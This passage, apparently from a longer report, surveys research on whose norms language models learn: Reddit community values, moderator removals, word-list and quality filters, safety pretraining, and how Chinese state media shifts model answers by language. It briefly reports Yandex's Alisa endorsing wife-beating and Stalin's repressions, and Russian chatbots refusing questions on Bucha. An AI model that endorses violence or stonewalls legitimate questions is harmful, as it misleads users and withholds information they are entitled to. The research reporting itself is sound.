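Such compromises matter because Reddit's communities want different things. In *What Makes Online Communities ‘Better’?*, Weld, Zhang and Althoff (2022) surveyed 2,769 users about 2,151 subreddits. Participants ranked the importance of nine features of a community, including content quality, trust, diversity and safety, defined as the absence of offensive or harassing behavior. Content quality ranked highest on average. Safety ranked highest in 171 communities and lowest in 176.

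Only 404 of the subreddits had at least three respondents, so many of these extreme rankings may reflect one or two people. Averages over many communities of the same type are more reliable. News communities, for example, ranked trust 2.6 places higher on average than meme-sharing communities did.

Members of the same community also disagreed with one another, and their ratings of its safety varied 47% more than their ratings of its other qualities. The people who have suffered harassment there may be too small a minority to affect the average much. Moderators gave more importance to safety than other members did, and less to members having a say in moderators' decisions. A developer could therefore get different answers about what a community approves of by consulting its moderators, its voters or a survey of its members.

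In *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities*, Borenstein, Arora and colleagues (2024) used text instead of a survey, applying classifiers to about nine million posts and comments from 11,616 subreddits. One classifier estimated whether a text concerned each of ten values from Schwartz's theory, such as tradition, security and achievement. Another estimated whether the text was for or against the value. They then averaged the results for each subreddit.

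Subreddits with similar descriptions or many of the same users tended to have similar values, but opposing communities sometimes did too. For example, r/Feminism and r/MensRights both strongly opposed conformity. The ten values are broad, so two groups can both dislike conformity and still disagree about almost every specific norm.

The individual results call for caution. The classifier labeled people in r/monarchism as often discussing tradition but opposing it, which is odd enough to suggest that it may have misread them. Two human annotators agreed only moderately about stance before discussing their differences. The researchers also used only texts with at least ten upvotes, so the results reflect what each community rewarded more than the full range of what its members wrote.

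Borenstein and colleagues also compared Reddit with surveys. Subreddits for more conservative American states discussed tradition more, with a correlation of 0.55. Across 32 countries, however, the average correlation between values on Reddit and values in surveys was practically zero (−0.03). A developer therefore cannot assume that training a model on a Portuguese subreddit, for example, will make it reflect the values of people in Portugal.

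*VALUESCOPE* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines 13 subreddits about gender, politics, science and finance. The researchers had a language model rewrite comments to be more or less formal, supportive, sarcastic and so on, while keeping the meaning the same. A separate model for each subreddit then predicted how many votes each version would get. In one illustration, changing "ty!" to "thank you" raises the predicted score from 2 to 5, and the researchers would attribute the 3-point increase to the added formality.

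This method revealed differences between closely related communities. People in r/askscience strongly preferred supportive answers, while those in r/shittyaskscience, which parodies it, had a weaker preference. All 13 communities preferred supportive comments to toxic ones to some degree. This result and the finding that prosocial comments often get fewer votes can both be true, because Goyal, Lambert and colleagues compared different comments, whereas Park and colleagues compared versions of the same comment. For example, a joke may get more votes than a kind remark even if people prefer a kind version of the joke to a cruel one.

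These are predictions about artificial comments, and the models picked the higher-scoring of two real comments only 74% of the time. Other results, based on what people actually wrote, show that those who posted in both r/stocks and r/wallstreetbets, which is known for profanity and risky investments, were more polite, supportive and formal in r/stocks. Giving each account equal weight therefore doesn't determine whose norms a model learns, because one person can follow different norms in different places.

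Norms also changed over time. In r/republican and r/democrats, the predicted preference for humor and supportiveness rose around the 2020 presidential election and then declined until 2023. Text from a few months around an election may not reflect what a community usually rewards.

### What to record before using a platform's data

A developer can preserve much of this information when collecting the data but may be unable to recover it later. The name of a platform and the number of comments are not enough to determine whose norms a corpus contains.

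| What to record | Why it helps |
|---|---|
| Surveys of the platform's users, with dates and countries | They show which groups are likely to be missing. |
| A coded identifier for each account, and the share of comments from the most active 1% and 10% | Developers can give less weight to people who post constantly. |
| The number of readers per thread, if the platform will provide it | A few replies from thousands of readers are weak evidence of what most readers think. |
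| The stance of replies to a sample of comments, alongside those comments' votes | Many agreeing replies under a heavily downvoted comment suggest that objectors stayed silent. |
| The community and date of each comment | Examiners can test whether a norm belongs to one group or one period. |
| The vote threshold, and when the developer collected the scores | New comments may not have had time to collect votes. |

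The same upvote threshold can affect communities very differently. Suppose a typical comment gets 3 upvotes in a small bereavement group and 50 in a large forum for jokes. Requiring 10 upvotes removes most comments from the first group and keeps most from the second. Goyal, Lambert and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each comment with others in its own community. A developer who does the same still has to decide how much text to take from each community. The subreddits in that study ranged from about 96,000 subscribers to 66.6 million, so the largest could easily dominate a corpus that included everything.

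Some automated accounts, or bots, post the same reminder of the rules thousands of times, which would teach a model to sound like an official notice. Goyal, Lambert and colleagues removed known moderation bots, along with moderators' own comments, before looking for values. A developer could do the same but keep the moderators' comments separately, as a record of each community's rules. Lists of known bots will miss accounts that pretend to be people. Unusually frequent posting and near-identical comments can help to find these accounts, though some people also post this way. A model trained on comments written by a chatbot may also learn the norms of another company's assistant.

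Bought votes are harder to detect from a corpus, which usually records a comment's score but not who voted. Developers can ask the platform what it does about vote manipulation and whether it corrects old scores. They can also choose filtering rules that are harder to exploit. Someone who buys three votes can get a page past a threshold of 3 karma, but would usually need many more to push a comment into the top 5% of a busy subreddit. To check whether votes affect the norms a model learns, developers can train two small models, one on all the comments and one on only those above the threshold, and ask both the same questions. If the models' stances differ, the votes have had an effect, and the developer should find out who cast them before treating them as a sign of quality.

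## What moderators and data filters remove

A comment with many upvotes can still be missing from a corpus. Moderators remove comments that don't fit the community they want to run, and developers later filter the remaining text, usually to make a model more capable or less offensive. Someone who has only the finished corpus can't see what either group removed.

### What Reddit's moderators remove

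In *The Internet's Hidden Rules* (2018), Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues copied Reddit comments as people posted them and checked each one a day later. If Reddit had replaced the text with its marker for a moderator's removal, they retrieved the original from their copy. This gave them 2.8 million removed comments from 100 large subreddits, posted between May 2016 and March 2017.

For each subreddit, the researchers trained a classifier to distinguish removed comments from those moderators had left up. They then applied all 100 classifiers to every removed comment to estimate whether the other communities would have removed it too. They grouped subreddits whose classifiers tended to agree, and three people read examples from each group to work out which norms the comments had broken.

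| Who enforces the norm | Norms found | Examples of what moderators remove |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all 100 subreddits | 8 | Racist and homophobic slurs, personal attacks, links to pornography, criticism of moderators |
| A group of subreddits | 21 | Jokes, personal anecdotes, comments that only say thanks, hostility toward Muslims and immigrants |
| A single subreddit | 15 | High-school science theories in r/askscience, guesses about other people's motives in r/BlackPeopleTwitter |

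Moderators enforce their own injunctive norms, which other members may not share. Members who criticize a moderator presumably think they should be able to, but moderators can remove the criticism. Many of these norms are unwritten, so a developer could not find them by reading each subreddit's guidelines.

The norms that nearly every subreddit enforces are the best supported, because at least 96 of the 100 classifiers had to agree. The others depend more on individual classifiers, whose average F1 score (a measure that counts both missed removals and false alarms) was only 71%. One norm, against "excessive hedging", covers 43 subreddits as different as r/aww and r/politics, and may be an error. The researchers also could not tell whether a person or a bot had removed a comment, or see the conversation around it. The three readers could not identify a norm for 32 of the 100 topics they examined.

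### Compliance without enforcement

If the moderators of a support forum remove 50 insults a month, the remaining text looks the same as text from a forum where nobody insults anyone. A model trained on it can learn that people there are polite (a descriptive norm), but not that they are required to be (an injunctive norm) or how anyone enforces that rule.

When moderators remove a comment, they often remove all the replies to it, so objections to an insult can disappear along with the insult. Chandrasekharan and colleagues set aside more than a million such replies, about 23% of all the removed comments they collected. Some of these were surely more insults, but others probably told the first person to stop. A model therefore learns how to answer insults mostly from places where moderators let them stand, and the people there may have objected to them least.

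When only some communities enforce a rule, the contrast between them can help a model learn it. A model that can identify r/askscience threads may learn to avoid personal anecdotes there, since people tell them freely elsewhere. Reddit provides no such contrast for a rule that every community enforces.

A developer who obtained the removed comments could use them to teach a model what moderators object to, but they would be an incomplete record. Some norms are so strong that nobody breaks them, and moderators never have to enforce them. If nobody on a bereavement forum has ever mocked the dead, the forum's removed comments contain no evidence that mockery is forbidden.

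### Word lists and toxicity classifiers

The simplest filter is a list of forbidden words. The developers of C4, a corpus of English web pages collected in 2019, discarded any page that contained a word from a public list originally compiled to keep rude suggestions out of a search engine. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared C4 with a version made without the list. The list removed about 8% of the pages but 21% of the text, probably because longer pages are more likely to contain a forbidden word.

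Only 31% of the removed pages in their sample were largely sexual, and others were about medicine, science, law or politics. Pages that mentioned sexual orientation were especially likely to be removed. When the researchers read 50 of the removed pages, they found that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Some discussed same-sex marriage or dating, so the filter removed ordinary conversation about relationships as well as pornography.

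The list also affected dialects unequally. It removed 42% of pages that a classifier labeled African American English and 32% of those labeled Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those labeled White-aligned English. These labels describe the text rather than its author, and they are often wrong. For *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025), three native speakers of African American English checked C4 pages that the same classifier had assigned to their dialect. They found features of the dialect in fewer than half. Many of the other pages were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The 42% figure is therefore weaker evidence of how the list treats Black Americans' writing than it first seems.

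A toxicity classifier judges a whole passage, so it can in principle distinguish a slur from a medical term. But it learns from people's labels, and those can be biased too. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, used labeled comments to make GPT-2 less toxic. They fine-tuned the model on nontoxic comments, or used the labels to guide or select its output, rather than filtering its pretraining corpus.

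They measured the side effects by perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. With one method, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by a factor of 4.3 on harmless tweets that contained words such as "gay" or "Muslim". The original model was already about three times worse at predicting African American English than White-aligned English. Under the strongest setting of another method, it became almost 400 times worse. Crowd workers found that the detoxified models' output went off topic more often when a prompt was in African American English.

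Xu and colleagues attribute this to the labels. Annotators who don't know the dialect often mistake it for abuse. People who attack a minority also tend to name it, so a classifier can learn to treat the name as a sign of toxicity. Filtering a corpus with such a classifier would probably remove harmless text for the same reasons, including much of what members of a minority write about their own lives.

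### Quality classifiers

Quality filters can remove far more text than toxicity filters. For GPT-3 (2020), OpenAI scored web pages by how closely they resembled Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had upvoted. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt this filter and applied it to articles from American high school newspapers. Articles from schools in wealthier, more educated and more urban areas scored higher on average. Each effect was modest. For example, a doubling of local home values was associated with a score one percentage point higher, and all the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

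The filter's treatment of style matters more for conversation. Opinion articles that used words such as "I" or "you" scored 5 points lower, and each doubling in length added 9 points. A filter like this works against online replies, which are usually short and personal. The filter also scored news from reliable and unreliable outlets about the same, so a high score did not mean that an article was accurate.

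Newer filters use different examples of good writing. The open corpus DCLM relies on a classifier to select pages. According to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026), the classifier's good examples are synthetic instructions with answers and top-scoring answers from r/ExplainLikeImFive, a subreddit where people ask for simple explanations. Votes in that subreddit therefore affect which web pages stay in the corpus.

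Another common approach is to score pages by their educational value. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a filter that rates how suitable a page is for teaching schoolchildren. In the later phases of pretraining, the developers kept only the top 50% of pages, and then the top 35%. *SmolLM2* (2025) compares FineWeb-Edu, a corpus selected in a similar way, with DCLM, which has more varied and conversational text. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu did better on academic tests, while those trained on DCLM did better on tests of common sense. Its developers chose a mix of 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM.

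Developers still filter out offensive content. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual and other "not safe for work" content, along with sensitive personal information. But a filter for educational value probably has a larger effect on how a base model talks to people. It favors people who explain things over people who joke, argue or console, though its designers may not object to consolation.

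These filters still remove some dialects more than others. Deas and colleagues examined 12 open corpora and found that the share of documents classified as African American English ranged from 0.18% in the lightly filtered RedPajama-v2 to 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu. Of the 16 automated filters they tested, 13 were more likely to remove African American English than White-aligned English. The test relied on the same error-prone classifier, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

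Keeping more of this text might not give a model a better picture of the people who speak the dialect. The three speakers thought that 51% of the C4 pages in which they recognized its features were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Some came from companies imitating the dialect in advertisements. The speakers also disagreed almost completely about which texts reinforced stereotypes, so a developer could not rely on just one speaker's judgment.

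### A filter on the 100-member forum

A filter can change the balance of opinion even if it doesn't select for opinion. On the forum where members argue about looking through a partner's phone, 150 comments approve and 70 disapprove. Suppose the people who approve swear more, so a toxicity filter removes 40% of their comments but only 10% of the disapproving ones. That leaves 90 approving and 63 disapproving comments, so the approving share falls from 68% to 59%.

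An ideal imitator that samples its replies would approve 59% of the time. One that always gives the most likely reply would still approve every time, so an examiner who looked only at that reply would conclude that the filter had done nothing. If the filter instead removed 60% of the approving comments, only 60 of them would remain, and the most likely reply would be disapproving.

To detect such effects, developers can keep a random sample of what each filter removes and have people label each item's stance, dialect and community. If removal rates differ between the two sides of a disagreement, the filter has shifted the data toward one of them. Developers may decide this is acceptable, for instance because the swearing was abusive, but they should know about it.

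### Whether to train on toxic text

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that filtering toxic text out of a corpus made a model write less of it but also made it worse at recognizing such text. Researchers have since disagreed about what to do with toxic text.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) argue for dealing with harmful text before training. They scored web pages from 0 to 5 for harmfulness and trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different versions of the data. Every model then received the usual safety training, after which nearly all harmful requests failed. But ordinary fine-tuning on math problems undid much of that protection, so the researchers measured how often harmful requests succeeded after the fine-tuning.

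| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Original web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a harm score of 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rewritten versions of moderately harmful text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals based on the most harmful text | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |

Simply removing harmful text made the model less safe. The researchers suggest that a model never trained on such text does not learn how to respond to it. Moderation leaves the same gap in forum threads, and the refusals help fill it by showing someone objecting.

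The researchers reduced the figure further, to about 8%, by inserting a warning marker throughout harmful passages during pretraining. When the finished model writes, a program compares several possible continuations and discards the half most likely to lead to that marker.

However, the objections in this data come from a model, Meta's Llama 3.1, rather than from any online community. The model rewrote the harmful text according to the researchers' instructions. In one example, it turned the caption of a postcard of a lynching into a conversation in which a parent gently explains racism to a child. Few people would object to that lesson, but on matters where people disagree, rewriting replaces the original writers' norms with those of the researchers and another company's model.

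Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, left the toxic text as it was. They trained models with about a billion parameters on C4 and added different amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive posts. They kept the amount of C4 the same, so any differences came from the 4chan text. They then tried several ways of making each model less toxic, including steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from a pattern associated with toxicity as it writes. The table gives the toxicity of the models' continuations of one set of prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100.

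| Method applied after pretraining | C4 only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference optimization | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The 4chan text made the untreated model more toxic, but every method of reducing toxicity then worked better on it. The researchers think a model trained on few toxic examples represents toxicity in a way that overlaps with unrelated ideas, so suppressing it also disturbs those ideas. With more examples, the model represents toxicity more distinctly. Tests of the models' internal activity support this, although average accuracy differed by only about one percentage point. Adding more than 10% 4chan text did not improve steering further.

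The strong steering that produced the score of 2.6 also made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. On these prompts, the model trained with 4chan was less toxic under weak steering than the clean one was under strong steering, and its predictions worsened much less. On a second set of prompts, however, the clean model under strong steering had the lower score (13.3, compared with 20.1). An automated classifier measured toxicity in both cases, and the published tests don't rule out that the models scored well by avoiding any mention of minorities, as the detoxified models of Xu and colleagues tended to.

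The two sets of results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. In both, a model trained only on clean text was harder to make safe later. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which studies how writing about AI affects models' behavior, recommends combining the approaches by adding good examples, putting bad ones in context and filtering selectively.

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), whose team overlaps with that of Maini and colleagues, found in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* that timing matters too. They trained models on safe text alone for the first 0%, 20%, 60% or 100% of pretraining, then added rewritten text and refusals for the remainder. With ordinary sampling, the base models that switched at 20% or 60% were the safest, and the one trained only on safe text was the least safe. With decoding that uses the warning marker, including the additions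 from the start worked best.

Harmful requests succeeded more often against models that Maini and colleagues trained on the original web text, which still contained harmful pages, than against those trained on the version with added rewritten text (38.8% against 33.6%). But that version also left out the most harmful pages, and the researchers did not try the kind of steering that worked well on the model trained with 4chan. They also measured whether models complied with harmful requests, while Li and colleagues mainly measured offensive language. A model can do either without the other, for example by politely explaining how to commit fraud. To settle the disagreement, researchers could take one set of toxic threads and train four otherwise identical models: one without the threads, one with them unchanged, one with warning markers added and one with rewritten versions. They could then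 give all four the same post-training and measure compliance, offensive language and how well each model predicts harmless text in several dialects. They would need to repeat this with much larger models, since those in both studies were tiny by current standards.

They should also fine-tune each model again on something unrelated. That step revealed the weakness of ordinary safety training in one study, but the other study did not include it. The result matters most for developers who publish their models, because anyone who downloads a model can switch the steering off and would then have the version that scored 49.5. A company that runs a model on its own servers can keep the steering on.

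## How language and state control of media change the norms

In September 2017, a screenshot spread across the Russian-speaking internet showing how two digital assistants answered "I feel sad". Google Assistant replied in English, "I wish I had arms so I could give you a hug." Alisa, from the Russian search company Yandex, replied in Russian, "No one said life was about having fun." Yandex's staff had written Alisa's reply in advance, so the contrast does not show that each assistant absorbed the norms of the people who speak its language.

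### What Yandex wrote and what Alisa learned

Aronson and Duportail (2018) interviewed Alisa's product manager, Ilya Subbotin, for *The Quantified Heart*, and he confirmed that the reply came from his team. Subbotin thought Russians would find an overly sweet assistant off-putting and would appreciate some irony and dark humor. Misha Bilenko, Yandex's head of machine intelligence, described Alisa as "a bit politically incorrect and unsympathetic" in MIT Technology Review's *In Russia, there's an AI helper that makes fun of you*.

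Aronson and Duportail attribute the two replies to different emotional cultures, one that treats sadness as a problem to manage and one that accepts suffering as part of life. They may be right about the cultures, but the Russian reply is evidence of what a product team believed its customers would like, not of how Russians usually answer a sad friend.

Other replies probably did come from data, since Yandex had also given Alisa a neural network for small talk, trained on text from the web. In October 2017 the artist and activist Daria Chermoshanskaya asked whether a husband may hit his wife. Alisa answered "of course", and added that the wife should be patient, love him and feed him. Alisa also spoke well of Stalin's repressions and said people should oppose gay marriage, according to East-West Digital News' *After praising stalinism, Yandex's AI assistant takes on Putin*.

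Yandex called the statements about violence unacceptable and promised more filtering. When Aronson and Duportail asked again six months later, Alisa said that a husband can hit his wife, although he shouldn't. Subbotin told them that Alisa must not endorse abusing women even if everyone around the team decided it was fine. Yandex used its own judgment to make Alisa harsher than Google's assistant and kinder than the text it was trained on.

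By 2024 Alisa was refusing to discuss the massacre of civilians in Bucha or the legal status of two occupied regions of Ukraine. Valery Fadeyev, who heads the Russian president's human rights council, objected to such refusals, whereas Chinese censors had objected to what BabyQ and XiaoBing said. The Moscow Times' *Russia's Human Rights Chief Slams Chatbots for Dodging Ukraine War Questions* (2024) reports that he was surprised that ChatGPT would answer and the Russian chatbots would not.

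### Why the language of a message matters

The word "lads" can shift a model's estimate of which forum a message belongs to. A whole message in Russian is much stronger evidence, because people nearly always answer a Russian message in Russian. A model that imitates its corpus perfectly would therefore answer a Russian message as Russian speakers do, even if Russian made up only 1% of the corpus.

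Language models don't fully separate the languages they learn. English dominates most training corpora, and a model trained on little text in another language has to rely partly on what it learned from English. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler et al., 2024) found signs that Meta's Llama 2 models, when working in other languages, often pass through an internal stage closer to English before producing the output word.

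Suppose 80% of the Chinese text about some policy is favorable, compared with 30% of the English text. A model that learned from each language separately would give favorable answers at the same rates. If its Chinese answers instead drew equally on both bodies of text, 55% of them would be favorable, and the gap between the languages would fall from 50 points to 25. A small gap can therefore mean either that the two groups of writers agree or that the model has applied one group's norms when answering in the other's language.

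The language of a message does not identify the writer's country. A message in Spanish could come from Madrid, Bogotá or Los Angeles, and the model will tend to answer with a mixture of their norms.

### Values in different languages

Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural Tendencies in Generative AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT established psychological tests in Chinese and English. Its answers in Chinese were more interdependent, with more emphasis on relationships and less on the individual. They were also more holistic, focusing more on context than on separate objects and categories. ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, showed similar differences. When asked to choose between advertisements, GPT was more likely in Chinese to recommend those with an interdependent message.

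These differences are in the direction cultural psychologists would expect. However, the tests are well known, and a model could have learned from books and articles how Chinese and American people supposedly differ. The differences also don't show that the model's answers in Chinese match those of people in China.

Models that are better at a language do not always match its speakers' values more closely. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, 2025) compared models' answers in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese with the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about subjects such as religion and family. Among Google's Gemma models, those that were better at a language did match its speakers' values more closely, but among OpenAI's models there was no such relationship. The consistency of a model's answers was a better predictor of the match than its skill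 in the language.

*LLMs and Cultural Values* (Bulté and Terryn, 2026) tested ten models on 63 survey questions in 11 languages. Changing the language changed the answers, but telling a model to take a country's perspective brought its answers closer to those of that country's people than asking in their language did. Doing both worked no better than naming the country in an English prompt. Whatever the language, the models remained closest to the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan.

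The studies are compatible, because a model's answers can change with the language without getting closer to the views of its speakers. People who write online in a language may differ from the rest of its speakers, as Borenstein and colleagues found when they compared subreddits with national surveys. Post-training may also push the model toward similar cautious, moderate answers in every language. Translating a chatbot into Danish therefore may not make its answers reflect Danish values.

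### Two Chinese encyclopedias

In some countries, the state also affects what people can write and read. In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, Yang and Roberts (2021) tested whether this changes what a program learns. They compared Baidu Baike, an encyclopedia subject to Chinese censorship, with Chinese-language Wikipedia, which is uncensored but regularly blocked in mainland China.

The researchers trained word embeddings on each encyclopedia. Embeddings represent every word as a list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it, so words used in similar contexts get similar lists. They then measured whether words such as "democracy" were closer to positive or negative adjectives. Associations for democracy, freedom, collective action, and figures and events in Chinese history differed greatly between the two encyclopedias. Democracy had more negative associations in the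 Baidu embeddings, and the Communist Party had more positive ones.

These differences also affected how other programs classified text. Yang and Roberts trained classifiers to label news headlines as positive or negative, using the same labeled examples but different embeddings. The classifiers disagreed systematically about political headlines, and the people who labeled the examples could not have caused the difference, since every classifier learned from the same labels.

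The comparison can't fully isolate the effect of censorship. Chinese Wikipedia has many contributors outside mainland China, including in Taiwan and Hong Kong, so the encyclopedias would probably differ somewhat even without censorship. Word embeddings are also much simpler than a language model, which can use context to represent several views of democracy at once.

### State-scripted news in a training corpus

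*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) traces this influence from the training corpus to the chatbot. Its six studies cover both text that the state promotes and text that it suppresses.

For the first study, the researchers collected 530,694 newspaper articles that they had traced to Chinese government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches President Xi Jinping's thought. They call these state-coordinated media. They then looked for the same wording in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public corpus of web pages with about 189 million Chinese documents.

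Two documents counted as a match if the cosine similarity of their five-word sequences was at least 0.2. If each document contains 200 different sequences, none of them repeated, the formula is simple:

similarity = shared sequences / 200

A pair would need to share 40 sequences to match. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs just above this threshold. One judged that 86% of them involved copying from each other or from a common source, and the other judged that 95% did.

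The search matched 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of the corpus. The share ranged from 3.3% to 24.0% among documents containing various political terms, and was close to the overall rate among documents about soccer and the weather. When the researchers searched for wording from Chinese Wikipedia in the same way, they found that the state-coordinated text was about 12 times as common. They also report a 41-fold difference, but that figure compares documents containing matching wording with pages from Chinese Wikipedia's own site.

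Only 12% of the matched documents came from known government or news sites. Others came from commercial sites, including those of a biotechnology company and a machinery manufacturer. Most shared some passages with official text rather than reprinting it in full. A corpus filter that excluded every known government and news site would therefore miss most of this material. The researchers' list of sites is incomplete, so the true share from official sources may be somewhat higher than 12%.

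Censorship and promotion can together raise the share of favorable writing about a policy without changing anyone's mind. Suppose 100 people write about a policy, 40 favorably and 60 critically. If censors remove half of the critical posts, the favorable share rises from 40% to 57%. If 30 websites then publish their own versions of one favorable official article, it rises to 70%. Removing exact duplicates, as had already been done for CulturaX, wouldn't necessarily solve this, because the text surrounding the article could differ from site to site.

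Developers of commercial models don't publish their training data, so the second study tested whether the models had seen such text. The researchers chose 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were distinctive of state-coordinated media, gave each model the first ten words and checked whether it could supply the rest. For an ending 20 characters long, a completion of the same length still counted as a match if it needed up to seven character changes.

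The GPT and Claude models completed between 3% and almost 10% of these phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the rest of CulturaX. This is good evidence that the models had seen the wording, but it doesn't show where they saw it, since a slogan can appear on thousands of sites. However, the models could also reproduce some passages chosen at random from widely reprinted articles.

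### Training a model on scripted articles

Finding official text in a corpus doesn't prove that it changes a model's answers, so the third study tested for an effect. The researchers made three versions of Llama 2 13B, an open model trained on very little Chinese, by giving it extra pretraining on scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar topics from the same years, or ordinary Chinese web pages of similar length. They then gave all three versions the same English training as an assistant and asked each one 144 questions about Chinese politics.

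GPT-4o compared each version's answers with those of the original model after the same assistant training. With only 6,400 scripted articles, the new model gave the answer more favorable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. This figure counts even slight differences, but the answers to one question show that some were large.

| Extra training text (64,000 documents) | Is China an autocracy? |
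|---|---|
| None | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government. |
| Ordinary Chinese web pages | Yes, under the leadership of the Communist Party. |
| Other state-controlled news | No, it is a socialist state with a hybrid political system. |
| Scripted news | No, it is a democracy that reflects the will of the people. |

All three kinds of text made the answers more favorable on average, so some of the 80% would have occurred without scripted news. The comparison between the two kinds of news is more informative, because they covered similar events and both came from state-controlled media, yet the scripted articles had a larger effect.

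The effect also spread to other languages, including English. It was strongest in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many written characters with simplified Chinese, and weaker in Korean. Official text in one language can therefore influence a model's answers to people who never read that language.

This experiment probably exaggerates the effect on a commercial model. Text used late in training tends to influence a model more, and here the Chinese articles came after nearly everything else. The researchers also used a method that needs less computation because it trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. They got similar results with the newer Llama 3.1 8B, and when they translated the assistant training into Chinese, but both models are small and old by current standards.

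A more realistic test would train two models from scratch on Chinese web text, one with the matched documents and one without. The researchers considered training many models from scratch too expensive, but developers have done comparable experiments on toxic text with models of about a billion parameters. Such a test would still miss part of the state's influence, because a developer can remove scripted articles from a corpus but can't include the criticism that censors deleted or that people were afraid to write.

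### Asking the same question in Chinese and English

If Chinese state media influence commercial models, the models' answers about China should be more favorable in Chinese than in English. To test this in the fourth study, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages. They translated the answers into one language so that the judges, nine research assistants fluent in Chinese, would not know which answer had originally been in Chinese. The judges chose the answer that was more positive about its subject.

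For questions about China, the assistants chose the answer from the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time. For questions about other countries, they chose it 52.8% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This control makes it less likely that the model is more positive about everything in Chinese. However, the assistants strongly preferred the Chinese version for some foreign subjects and the English version for others.

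The researchers then had GPT-4o and Claude Opus judge a larger set of answers. On questions about China, the Chinese-language answer was more favorable 73% of the time for GPT-3.5, 84% for GPT-4o, 69% for Claude Sonnet and 88% for Claude Opus, so the larger model in each family had the larger gap. Several models were also more favorable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but not consistently to Britain or the United States. This pattern fits the influence of Chinese official media better than a general tendency to flatter governments.

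The pattern also held in the fifth study, which used real questions, including 822 ChatGPT prompts and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites, all mentioning Xi or the Communist Party. In a wider sample of Chinese political messages to ChatGPT, half were requests for help producing text, such as a school essay or a work document, and 30% were requests for information or opinions. Official phrasing could therefore pass from a corpus into a model's answer, and then into an essay that somebody publishes under their own name.

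The experiment with Llama 2 makes state media a plausible cause of the gap, but none of this proves that they are the only cause. People who write in Chinese may on average think better of China's government than people who write about it in English, for reasons that include schooling and national pride as well as propaganda.

### Press freedom in 37 countries

China could be unusual, so the sixth study looked for the same pattern elsewhere. The researchers chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language. They asked four models about each country's leaders and institutions in both English and the national language, using about 134 prompts per country. They compared the results with each country's score in the World Press Freedom Index.

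For countries with less press freedom, the models tended to give more favorable answers in the local language than in English. For the freest countries, the Claude models showed little difference between the languages, and the GPT models were sometimes less favorable in the local language. One possible reason is that a free press publishes a lot of criticism of its own government, much of which nobody translates.

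The researchers checked several other explanations. If a language simply made a model more positive, the model's answers about the United States and China should have changed in the same way, but they didn't. The pattern held when the researchers used other measures of press freedom and when they compared with Spanish instead of English. Comparisons with Chinese gave similar results, except with Claude Sonnet.

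Even with these checks, a correlation between countries does not prove a cause. Countries with little press freedom also differ from other countries in wealth, education and the amount of text their people put online. The 70% rule makes it easier to link a language to one government, but it leaves out languages such as Arabic and Spanish, in which text from one country can offset censorship in another. The results may not apply to those languages.

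Institutions other than states could also have this effect. In a smaller study, the researchers examined what models say about vaccine schedules in over 59 countries, and found signs that public health agencies also influence answers in languages used mainly in one country. An agency publishes a lot of text with consistent wording, just as a propaganda department does. Most people would welcome the agency's influence, so we can't judge whether the result is good or bad from the mechanism alone.

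### Results for newer models

Developers had retired most of the models in these studies by the time *Nature* published the studies, so the researchers repeated the main tests on newer models and posted the results on a companion website. Its *Model Audit* covers nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, and uses a panel of six models as judges. All nine were still more favorable toward China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

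The pattern across countries also persisted. Messing, one of the researchers, reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favorable answers in the local language. That is very strong for country-level data, but it has the same limits as the original correlation.

DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model from a Chinese company, gave the more favorable answer in Chinese in only 59% of comparisons. The gap between languages was small because its English answers already praised China's political system, using official phrases such as "whole-process people's democracy". An examiner who looked only at the gap could have mistaken this for balance.

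To avoid that mistake, the team's *Cross-Model Audit* also compares models with one another in the same language. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a strength s and estimates the probability that competitor A beats competitor B:

P(A beats B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

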